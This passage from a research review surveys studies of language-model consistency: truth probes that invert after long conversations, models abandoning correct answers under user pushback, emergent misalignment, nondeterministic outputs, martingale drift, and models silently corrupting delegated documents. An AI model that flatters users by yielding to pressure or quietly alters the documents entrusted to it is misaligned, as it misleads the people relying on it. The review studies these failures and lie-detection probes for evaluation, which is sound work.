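The chakras result is stronger than the consciousness result. People disagree about whether a model could be conscious, so the "correct" answers to those questions are debatable. The consciousness figures are also all multiples of 1/22, which suggests there were 22 questions, and 8 right out of 22 is not clearly worse than guessing.

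Generic facts appear stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where the probe worked best on generic questions, including during these conversations. But the pattern was much the same at every layer where the probe worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the model.

Several variations help to explain the inversion:

- **A live conversation.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness chat and let Gemma write its own replies. The topic questions inverted in much the same way, so it made little difference who had written the model's side.
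- **A two-sided argument.** In a scripted debate, two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- **A late correction.** At the end of the chakras chat, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticizes its earlier claims. The topic margin moved much of the way back but did not fully recover.
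- **Fiction.** When the model had written a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, though still much less than the conversations.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but somewhat weaker inversion, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The researchers could confirm only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, because that model answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

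The last experiment used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Steering along it made "yes" more likely when the prompt contained no conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it made "yes" more likely both before and after the conversation. A successful check in one long conversation therefore does not guarantee that steering will work in another.

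### A changed belief, a role or a changed direction

The inversion could mean that the conversation changes what the model believes. This would explain why the answers and the probe readings change together while those for unrelated facts don't. But a belief shouldn't reverse every time the other side of a debate speaks, and it would be odd for a replayed script to change it about as much as a real exchange does.

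Lampinen and colleagues favor a second interpretation, that the hidden states reflect the role the model is playing. The direction might encode what the current speaker would assert as true. In a plain chat, the speaker is a factual assistant, so what it would assert matches the truth. The debate result fits this interpretation well, and so does the weak effect of stories, where the model narrates claims without asserting them itself.

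But playing a role doesn't always change a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on claims that are now known to be false but that the figure would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. With a prompt describing the character, the model took on the identity in every test, but the probe's scores for these claims hardly changed.

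Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers also had little effect on the probe's scores. On a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, it raised the claims' scores by 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave broadly, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

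These results are hard to reconcile with the chakras conversation, and the difference in method may partly explain why. Sturgeon and colleagues scored whole statements placed in the user's turn, while the DeepMind study scored a "yes" or "no" in the model's own turn. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn, so placement alone probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. A character description may have less effect than many turns in which the model appears to make the claims.

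A third reading is that the probe's direction no longer represents what it did when the researchers fitted it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how context changes truth directions in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the hidden state behind a false response from the one behind a true response, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The angle between the two vectors was close to 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle ones. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it.

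The margin depends on the same kind of difference between hidden states. If a probe's weights pointed exactly along the old truth vector, the margin would shrink as the vector turned and become negative beyond 90°. A fitted probe rarely aligns exactly with that vector, so a smaller turn could also make the margin negative. The same probe still worked on generic questions in the same conversation, so any turn must be specific to the topic.

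In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on first answers from Qwen2.5-7B and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. Its score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one. In that model, this probe too seems to have tracked something other than truth, namely whether the model would keep its answer. On held-out questions, the result did not hold in four of the other five models.

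The three readings have different consequences for probes that monitor a model for lies:

- **If the belief changed,** the probe is reading the model correctly. The model is sincerely wrong, so a lie detector should stay silent, and detecting the error requires an outside source.
- **If the model is playing a role,** the probe reports what is true for the character. A monitor could ask the same question in a fresh conversation and compare the two readings.
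- **If the direction changed its meaning,** a reading is only reliable in the kinds of conversation where someone has checked the probe against known answers.

Checking the probe with generic facts would not be enough in any of these cases. In the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed that check while scoring false claims about chakras as more factual than true ones.

### When a user doubts the answer

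Another way to tell a belief from a role is to challenge the model and see whether it still defends its claim. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a claim into the model's previous turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model fine-tuned to play historical figures defended the figures' false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for claims that were true both then and now. The model with emergent misalignment defended 56% of false claims.

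Most studies of user doubt start from the model's own answers. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT-Consistency, a benchmark that tests how well models keep to correct answers. It used eight kinds of follow-up message, including a plain "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. The user repeated the same message for eight rounds in one experiment and sent all eight in random order in another.

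Their position-weighted consistency score counts early rounds more than late ones:

PWC = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer in round i is correct and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1/2, so each round counts for more than all later rounds combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is wrong only in round 1 (1, 0, 1, 1) scores 1.22, while one that is wrong only in round 3 (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 1.56. The score requires an answer key, so it measures whether the model stays correct, not just whether its answers agree.

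| Model | Accuracy in follow-up rounds (%) | Average round of first change | PWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 6.84 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1 | 4.38 | 1.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-max | 60.9 | 6.02 | 1.64 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 5.28 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.8 | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.6 | 4.59 | 1.45 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85% compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but it changed its answers sooner. Repeating one message had little effect on accuracy, while using a mix of messages lowered it considerably for some models. Telling GPT-4o that its user was friendly reduced its average accuracy from 71% to 64%.

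Li and colleagues focus on answers that were correct at first, so every change counts as a failure. A model that never changed its mind about anything would get a perfect score. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, also challenged wrong answers. The table gives the share of answers each model kept, averaged over four datasets:

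| Model | Correct answers kept (%) | Wrong answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7 | 27.2 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.8 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 33.2 |

All seven models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to discriminate best between the two, but largely because of one dataset of school math problems. It kept none of its wrong answers there, but it had only about 19 of them, having answered 98.1% of the 1,000 problems correctly. Without that dataset, the gap between the rates at which it kept correct and wrong answers is 18 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o.

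Pal and colleagues also checked whether models keep an answer more often when they are more confident in it. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept. The correlation averaged 0.84 across the datasets for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts it was −0.89, meaning the model tended to keep answers less often when it was more confident in them.

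How often a model gives up a correct answer when challenged also depends heavily on the questions. Gemma 2 9B gave up about half of its correct answers in the table above, and between 22% and 43% when Pal and colleagues compared five phrasings of the challenge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions the model still answered correctly when the order of the options changed, which leaves out lucky guesses. When the user objected without offering an argument or another answer, Gemma 2 9B gave up only 0.8% of these answers, but Llama 3.1 8B still gave up 38.6%.

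### Justified revision and yielding to pressure

A user's doubt can be a good reason to change an answer. Suppose a model is 70% confident and the user objects to 80% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence after an objection should be

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so it should now doubt its answer. If the user objects to every answer, right or wrong, the objection carries no information and the confidence should stay at 70%. The same message can justify a change in one conversation and not in another.

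Pal and colleagues tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when they receive real evidence. They measured the probability a model gave to diabetes after seeing part of a patient's record, and again after seeing the rest. They also asked the model how likely the additional measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what the second probability should be under Bayes' rule. The typical gap between the model's second probability and the calculated one was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

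Some of this gap may come from poor estimates of how likely the measurements are, which is hard to judge. In a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on those estimates, six of the seven models predicted the real diagnosis less accurately after seeing the full record than after seeing only part of it.

Models often adopt the user's answer to a factual question, whether or not it is correct. Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once. Further requests to answer again corrected two of them, while stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A plausible wrong answer from the user also overturned many of the model's correct answers.

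Stronger models do take into account who endorses an answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models exam questions with prompts in which a source, such as the user or an expert, endorsed a wrong answer. The models followed experts and reference works more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the trustworthy source's. They followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were not just trying to please the user.

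Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model that rarely changes its answer is not necessarily better. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a reliable source, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Opus resisted the user much more than Sonnet did, but it hardly distinguished the user from the reliable source.

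The two tendencies also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that contributed to yielding to users. The models then yielded less but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same.

### Consistency as the context grows

When a question has only one right answer, a model may change its answer because it never knew the right one, which makes consistency hard to separate from knowledge. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. The model can choose any option, and the test checks whether its belief stays the same after the context grows.

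Larger models did not consistently hold steadier beliefs, but models further trained on code and mathematical text did. These models also made more logical errors when reasoning from their beliefs.

Conversely, a model's answers can fit together even though the belief behind them changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks one of ten items and answers yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate branch of the conversation which item it had picked. A model might start with a polar bear and later name a panda, having given only answers that were true of both. The target changed in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

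## Answering the same question many times in a row

When a user pushes back, the new message can change a model's answer. Repeating a question adds no evidence, so a model with a settled view should keep giving each answer at the same rate. Researchers test this with independent repeats, which each start a new conversation, and sequential repeats, in which the model sees its earlier answers.

### Independent repeats at temperature zero

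Independent repeats at temperature 0 often give different texts, though they should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, a mode agreement of 0.078 if every distinct text counts as a separate answer. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a factual disagreement.

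The lab traces the variation to the way servers process requests:

1. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
2. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. For speed, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.
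4. This slightly changes the token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may come out on top.
5. Every later token then follows from a different text.

When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the result was always the same, which is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. All 1,000 Feynman texts were also identical when the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Such software makes the model slower, by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Researchers who run their own models can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service usually can't control how it batches their requests. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed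 controls only the randomness of sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Changing the hardware has similar effects. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, produced texts that diverged at some point on over 90% of 500 math problems when the computation used a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% when it used 32 bits. In one near tie, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have".

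The model's accuracy on those 500 problems varied much less than the text it produced, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points across the 12 setups in the 16-bit format. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points, or about three problems.

As with rewording, a stable average can hide changes in the answers to individual questions. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a question-answering system built on GPT-4o-mini, all at temperature 0. The best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers out of 1,540. The first two runs had 1,200 and 1,199 correct answers, but the second did better in two categories of question and worse in another. At least five questions must therefore have switched between right and wrong. Some of these switches may come from the model that graded the answers.

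Whole texts vary more than verdicts when a model is run repeatedly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 produced about 24 distinct outputs per 100 runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57 when the prompt varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9 and 27. A comparison of varied prompts therefore needs repeated runs of the same prompt as a control.

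*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects are negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeats at temperature 0 can therefore reveal that two tokens were close in probability, but they measure a model's answer distribution poorly. To measure that distribution, researchers have to sample at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, so researchers have to use one of these methods anyway.

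### When the model sees its earlier answers

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same multiple-choice questions 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation, shuffling the options each time. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in 70% of the separate conversations. In the single conversation, where it could see its earlier choices, it chose all ten digits about equally often.

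The table shows GPT-4o's results for three types of question. It follows the answer that was most common in separate conversations:

| Type of question | Share in separate conversations | Share in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard factual question | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The B-score of an answer is its share of responses when the question is asked in separate conversations minus its share when the question is repeated in one conversation. Vo and colleagues use it to detect answers that a model favors without good reason and as a warning sign of errors. On easy factual questions, the most common answer's share stayed high and hardly changed.

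These results are hard to explain by copying. If GPT-4o simply repeated its first answer to a hard question, about 68% of conversations would contain only the favored answer, and its average share would remain 0.68. Vo and colleagues suggest that the model reconsiders when it sees its history. But people often repeat a question because they are unhappy with the answer, so a model trained on human conversations may respond by offering a different one. The sizes of the changes are also uncertain because there were only nine questions of each type.

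Other models do stick to what they said, as Qwen2.5-7B mostly did in Tran's experiments after further requests to answer again.

### The martingale condition

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, treat a model's probabilities for the possible answers as its belief, and ask how this belief should behave when the model repeatedly answers the same question. Write θₙ for the probabilities of the next answer after the model has already given n answers. The belief satisfies the martingale condition if, for every n and k,

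E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n answers] = θₙ

E is the average over all the answers the model might give in between, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. In words, the model's future probabilities should on average equal its present ones.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.4. It then answers once, and we look at its new probability for A:

| | New P(A) if it answered A | New P(A) if it answered B | Average |
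|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60 |
| Drifting | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54 |

Both models change their belief after every answer, which the condition allows. But the second model's belief in A falls by 0.06 on average, even though the model has only drawn an answer from its own probabilities. If the model could predict this drop, its initial belief of 0.60 would be unjustified.

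The same drift shows up in the answers themselves. The second model chooses A with probability 0.60 the first time and 0.54 the second. Researchers can therefore look for drift by running many sequences and comparing how likely each option is at different positions. By this standard, GPT-4o's drop from 0.68 to 0.39 on hard questions is a large drift.

Bayesian reasoning requires the condition whenever the order of the observations carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used it to test whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. In one task, models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 saw the results of 50 simulated coin flips and continued the sequence. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent over 100 flips.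 All but one of the models tested clearly failed a similar task with normally distributed numbers. Falck and colleagues call it an "introspective hallucination" when a model changes its predictions by questioning itself.

### Early drift and later stability

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the condition also fails on ordinary questions. They used multiple-choice questions because a program can read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. Their procedure, prompted predictive resampling, works as follows:

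1. The prompt tells the model to judge how likely each option is to be correct and then write a long list of letters, 100 in Llama's case, each drawn at random according to those judgments.
2. Before each letter, the researchers record the model's probabilities for the options.
3. The model samples a letter, which becomes part of the text it sees for the next one.
4. The researchers repeat the whole sequence many times and average the probabilities at each position.

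They first tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options per question. The average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. They then measured drift on 50 questions as the distance between the model's probabilities for the next answer and its average probabilities several answers later. In the invented example above, this distance is |0.54 − 0.60| + |0.46 − 0.40| = 0.12. Drift was again largest at the start, and OLMo-3-7B showed the same pattern.

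Kim and colleagues compare the early phase to burn-in, the first stretch of a random simulation, which statisticians usually discard. They suggest that the model gets information about its own uncertainty from the list of earlier answers, with identical letters indicating confidence and mixed letters indicating doubt. A few letters provide little information, but a longer list provides enough for the model to settle.

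This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the coin-flip task, where short sequences were fine and long ones drifted. One likely reason is that Falck and colleagues started with 50 observations in the prompt, so their models never had to work from almost no history. Falck and colleagues also point out that small failures accumulate over a sequence. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failing, 22% of 25-step sequences would contain a failure, compared with 63% of 100-step sequences.

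Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail even when the average belief stays constant. Suppose the belief in A rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in half of the sequences and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the other half. The average stays at 0.6, but anyone who knew the starting belief could predict whether it would rise or fall.

A score from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, detects this kind of failure. It is the slope M in the regression

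change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M should be 0 under the martingale condition, and it is 1 in the example just given. He and colleagues applied M to written reasoning instead of repeated answers. A second model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly the text favored a conclusion at each step. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate in combinations where M was further from 0.

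The ratings may have another explanation. A model may lean strongly toward a conclusion from the start but take several steps to write down its reasons. The judge would then rate the belief as growing stronger, even though only the text had changed. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

### Seed answers and fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift in two ways. The simpler one was to give the model a history from the start. They asked the question in the normal way several times, in separate conversations, and put these seed answers at the beginning of the list. Five seed answers removed most of the early drift on the example question.

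The other method is fine-tuning with what they call a self-consistency loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σ p_later(a) log p_earlier(a)

The sum runs over the options, and the formula does not use the correct answer. The earlier probabilities are for an answer one to five places ahead, and the later ones are for an answer further on, up to six places ahead. Training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target, so it adjusts only the earlier ones. In the drifting example, the earlier probability of A is 0.60 and the later one is 0.54, which gives a loss of 0.697 (with natural logarithms). The loss is lowest, at 0.690, when the earlier probability is also 0.54.

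Fine-tuning reduced drift in both models on all three benchmarks, and combining it with seeds reduced drift the most. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by their probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy, so lower is better. ARC contains school science questions, and TinyMMLU contains exam questions.

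| Method | Accuracy (%): CommonsenseQA / ARC / TinyMMLU | ECE: CommonsenseQA / ARC / TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 78.0 / 80.5 / 61.2 | 0.107 / 0.125 / 0.246 |
| Repeated, no seeds | 50.0 / 62.6 / 46.0 | 0.127 / 0.162 / 0.176 |
| Repeated, 1 seed | 74.0 / 77.8 / 59.2 | 0.152 / 0.170 / 0.154 |
| Repeated, 5 seeds | 78.0 / 80.7 / 61.2 | 0.197 / 0.126 / 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 seed | 78.0 / 81.5 / 62.3 | 0.114 / 0.194 / 0.123 |
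| Fine-tuned, 5 seeds | 77.0 / 80.5 / 62.2 | 0.067 / 0.085 / 0.157 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their methods reduce drift without sacrificing accuracy. This is true of the fine-tuned model, but repetition without seeds lowered accuracy by 15 to 28 points. In that case, the model settled on a stable distribution, but a much worse one than it gives when asked directly. OLMo-3.1-32B, a larger model, had the same problem, with an accuracy on CommonsenseQA of 56.0% without seeds and 75.2% with five.

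Calibration improved less regularly. The fine-tuned Llama with five seeds had a lower calibration error than the directly questioned model on all three benchmarks. Seeds reduce drift, but without fine-tuning, five seeds raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.127 to 0.197. For OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU, fine-tuning nearly doubled the error with five seeds, from 0.151 to 0.299. Repetition without seeds had the lowest error there, 0.094, but was right only 44% of the time. Small differences mean little with 100 to 200 questions per test, but these are fairly large.

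Kim and colleagues state that the martingale condition is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian coherence, and that a model that satisfies it can still be badly calibrated. In the extreme case, a model that makes the same error with probability 1 every time has no drift.

Another gap is that the accuracy and calibration tables don't show whether the fine-tuning made seeds unnecessary, which was its purpose. The tables include the fine-tuned models only with seeds.

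### A settled belief or copied answers

Kim and colleagues describe the stable distribution as the model's true belief, which it doesn't reach immediately. But the probabilities could also level off because the model copies the list in its context.

The martingale condition cannot distinguish these explanations, because copying satisfies it. Suppose a model has an initial belief p in option A and gives its first answer a weight of w when it answers again. Its new belief is (1 − w)p + w if it answered A and (1 − w)p if it answered B. The average is

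p[(1 − w)p + w] + (1 − p)(1 − w)p = p

for any value of w. The coherent model in the earlier example is of this kind, with p = 0.6 and w = 0.25. A model with w = 1 always repeats its first answer and still passes perfectly.

Both explanations predict an average probability of 0.6 for A, but they differ on individual sequences. If the model has a settled belief, every sequence should end near 0.6. A model that always repeats its first answer would end with certainty in A in 60% of sequences and certainty in B in the other 40%. In the theory that Kim and colleagues use, the spread of end points measures how uncertain the model is about its own belief, so copying could easily be mistaken for uncertainty.

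The prompt tells Llama to draw every letter independently, without taking its previous letters into account. A model that followed this instruction would have the same probabilities on every line, so the early drift shows that Llama's earlier letters influence its later ones.

The seeds also influence the final belief. Five seeds raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 50% to 78%, exactly the accuracy of direct questioning. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding only makes the model reach the same average final belief sooner. This would follow if the seeds had the same distribution as the first letters that the model writes under the repetition prompt, but they come from a different, much shorter prompt. The model may be copying the seeds, or the seeds may counteract an effect of the long prompt, which also contains sample lists of letters.

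Seeding the list with answers the model would rarely give could help settle the question. If Llama confidently answers D when asked directly, the list could start with five Bs. A model with a settled belief should gradually return to D, while one that mainly copies should keep writing B.

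## Converting a text and back, and rewriting it repeatedly

Researchers can also test consistency by converting or rewriting a whole text several times. A round trip converts the text to another form and back. The result should match the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for the step in between. Repeated rewriting has no correct result to compare against, so researchers can only observe how the text changes and whether it eventually stops changing.

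### Back-translation

Round trips come from machine translation. Wangni (2024), in *Language Models and Cycle Consistency for Self-Reflective Machine Translation*, starts from the conjecture that a good translation contains everything a strong model needs to recover the original sentence. The method has four steps:

1. Translate a text several times at different temperatures to get several candidates.
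2. Translate each candidate back.
3. Score each result by how many words and word sequences it shares with the original.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Wangni tested Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models on 100 short paragraphs written by GPT-4. Scores rose with model size and with the number of candidates, which Wangni takes as confirmation that the score measures translation quality. But the best of ten scores will usually be higher than the best of two, whatever the score measures. Larger models might also score higher because they are better at restoring the original from a flawed translation.

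*INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarizes mixed results from comparing round-trip scores with independent ratings. In early work, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was converted back perfectly, and round-trip scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the first translation. Later scores based on meaning correlated well with human ratings of whole translation systems, but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Round trips can therefore help rank systems, but they are weak evidence of how well any one sentence was translated.

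Back-translation can still be useful to people who don't read the target language. In a study with physicians, it revealed a serious mistake in the instructions for a high-risk drug more often than automatic quality estimates did. But in another study, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident without making their translations better.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad translation either. If a subtitle translator replaces "Break a leg!" with the local way of wishing someone luck, the back-translation may be "Good luck!", which shares no words with the original. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026), a paper on subtitle translation, treats low overlap after back-translation as a sign of free translation.

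The round-trip score seems to carry some information about translation quality. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two small models to recover the original sentence and reports better translation in both directions. A higher round-trip score alone would not show that translation improved, since the models were trained to raise that score.

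### Chained edits to documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used round trips to test how well models edit work documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task is a pair of opposite instructions. For an accounting ledger, the first instruction is to split the entries into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files into one, sorted by date.

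The test works as follows:

1. The model receives the document and the first instruction, along with related documents that it doesn't need.
2. In a new session, it receives the edited document and the opposite instruction. It can't see the original, so it can't simply copy it.
3. A program compares the result with the original.
4. The result becomes the starting document for the next pair of instructions.

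Each instruction counts as one interaction, so a round trip takes two. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = similarity(original document, document after k interactions)

The similarity is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a complete loss. A separate program calculates it for each field. For recipes, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. If these parts have similarities of 0.9, 1 and 0.5, the recipe scores 0.36 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.86. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing 200 g to 0.2 kg does not.

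Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips. The table shows eight of them, all older than the strongest models of late 2026:

| Model | RS@2 (%) | RS@10 (%) | RS@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
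| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, but most of the loss came from a few large failures, so the average does not describe a typical document. Depending on the model, round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for 81 to 97% of the total loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no such failure, and the other 38% lost roughly 40 points each to failures of this size.

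Across all 19 models in Laban and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between scores after one round trip and scores after ten is 0.97, so a single round trip predicts the final ranking very well. Laban and colleagues nevertheless argue that performance after two interactions (one round trip) does not predict performance after 20. Their best example is an unusual pair, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten.

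One round trip is less useful for predicting how much content a model will eventually lose. If every round trip had preserved the same share as the first, Kimi K2.5 would have ended at 39%, but it ended at 64%. Losses may slow down because a model can't lose the same content twice, but they didn't stop. GPT-5.4 fell below 60% when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions.

Several other factors affected the scores:

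- **Length.** After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000.
- **Irrelevant documents.** Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.
- **Tools.** Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average when they could read and write files and run code. The researchers note that their tool setup was basic.
- **Field.** Python code was the only field in which most models finished with at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

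Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it, which a user may find harder to notice. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the study as a controlled test of how well models preserve information.

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) arranges round trips in a tree instead of a chain. Each text branches into one new text for each pair of opposite conversions. With two pairs, such as English to French and back, and English to German and back, the tree has two texts at the first level and eight at the third. GPT-4o mini had the best translation score at the third level (98.0%), and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best score for code (85.1%).

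For four of five language pairs, the tree scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the rankings from a 2024 translation competition. This supports using the scores to compare models, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini preserved 98% of the content. The comparison with the rankings used embeddings, which can miss small changes with large consequences. Laban and colleagues compared embedding scores with their own field-specific scores and found that damaged documents often had very high embedding similarity to the originals. GPT-5.4 did only somewhat better as a judge. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the field-specific scores, and 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length.

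### From numbers to probability words and back

Numbers are easier to compare than translations or documents. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave models a probability between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model which number that phrase represents. If a model turns 20 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 25, the round-trip error is 5.

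The researchers used 30 random numbers and repeated each round trip five times. They compared each model's average error with two baselines:

- **A constant guess.** Always answering 50 gives an expected error of 25, because a random number between 0 and 100 is on average 25 away from 50.
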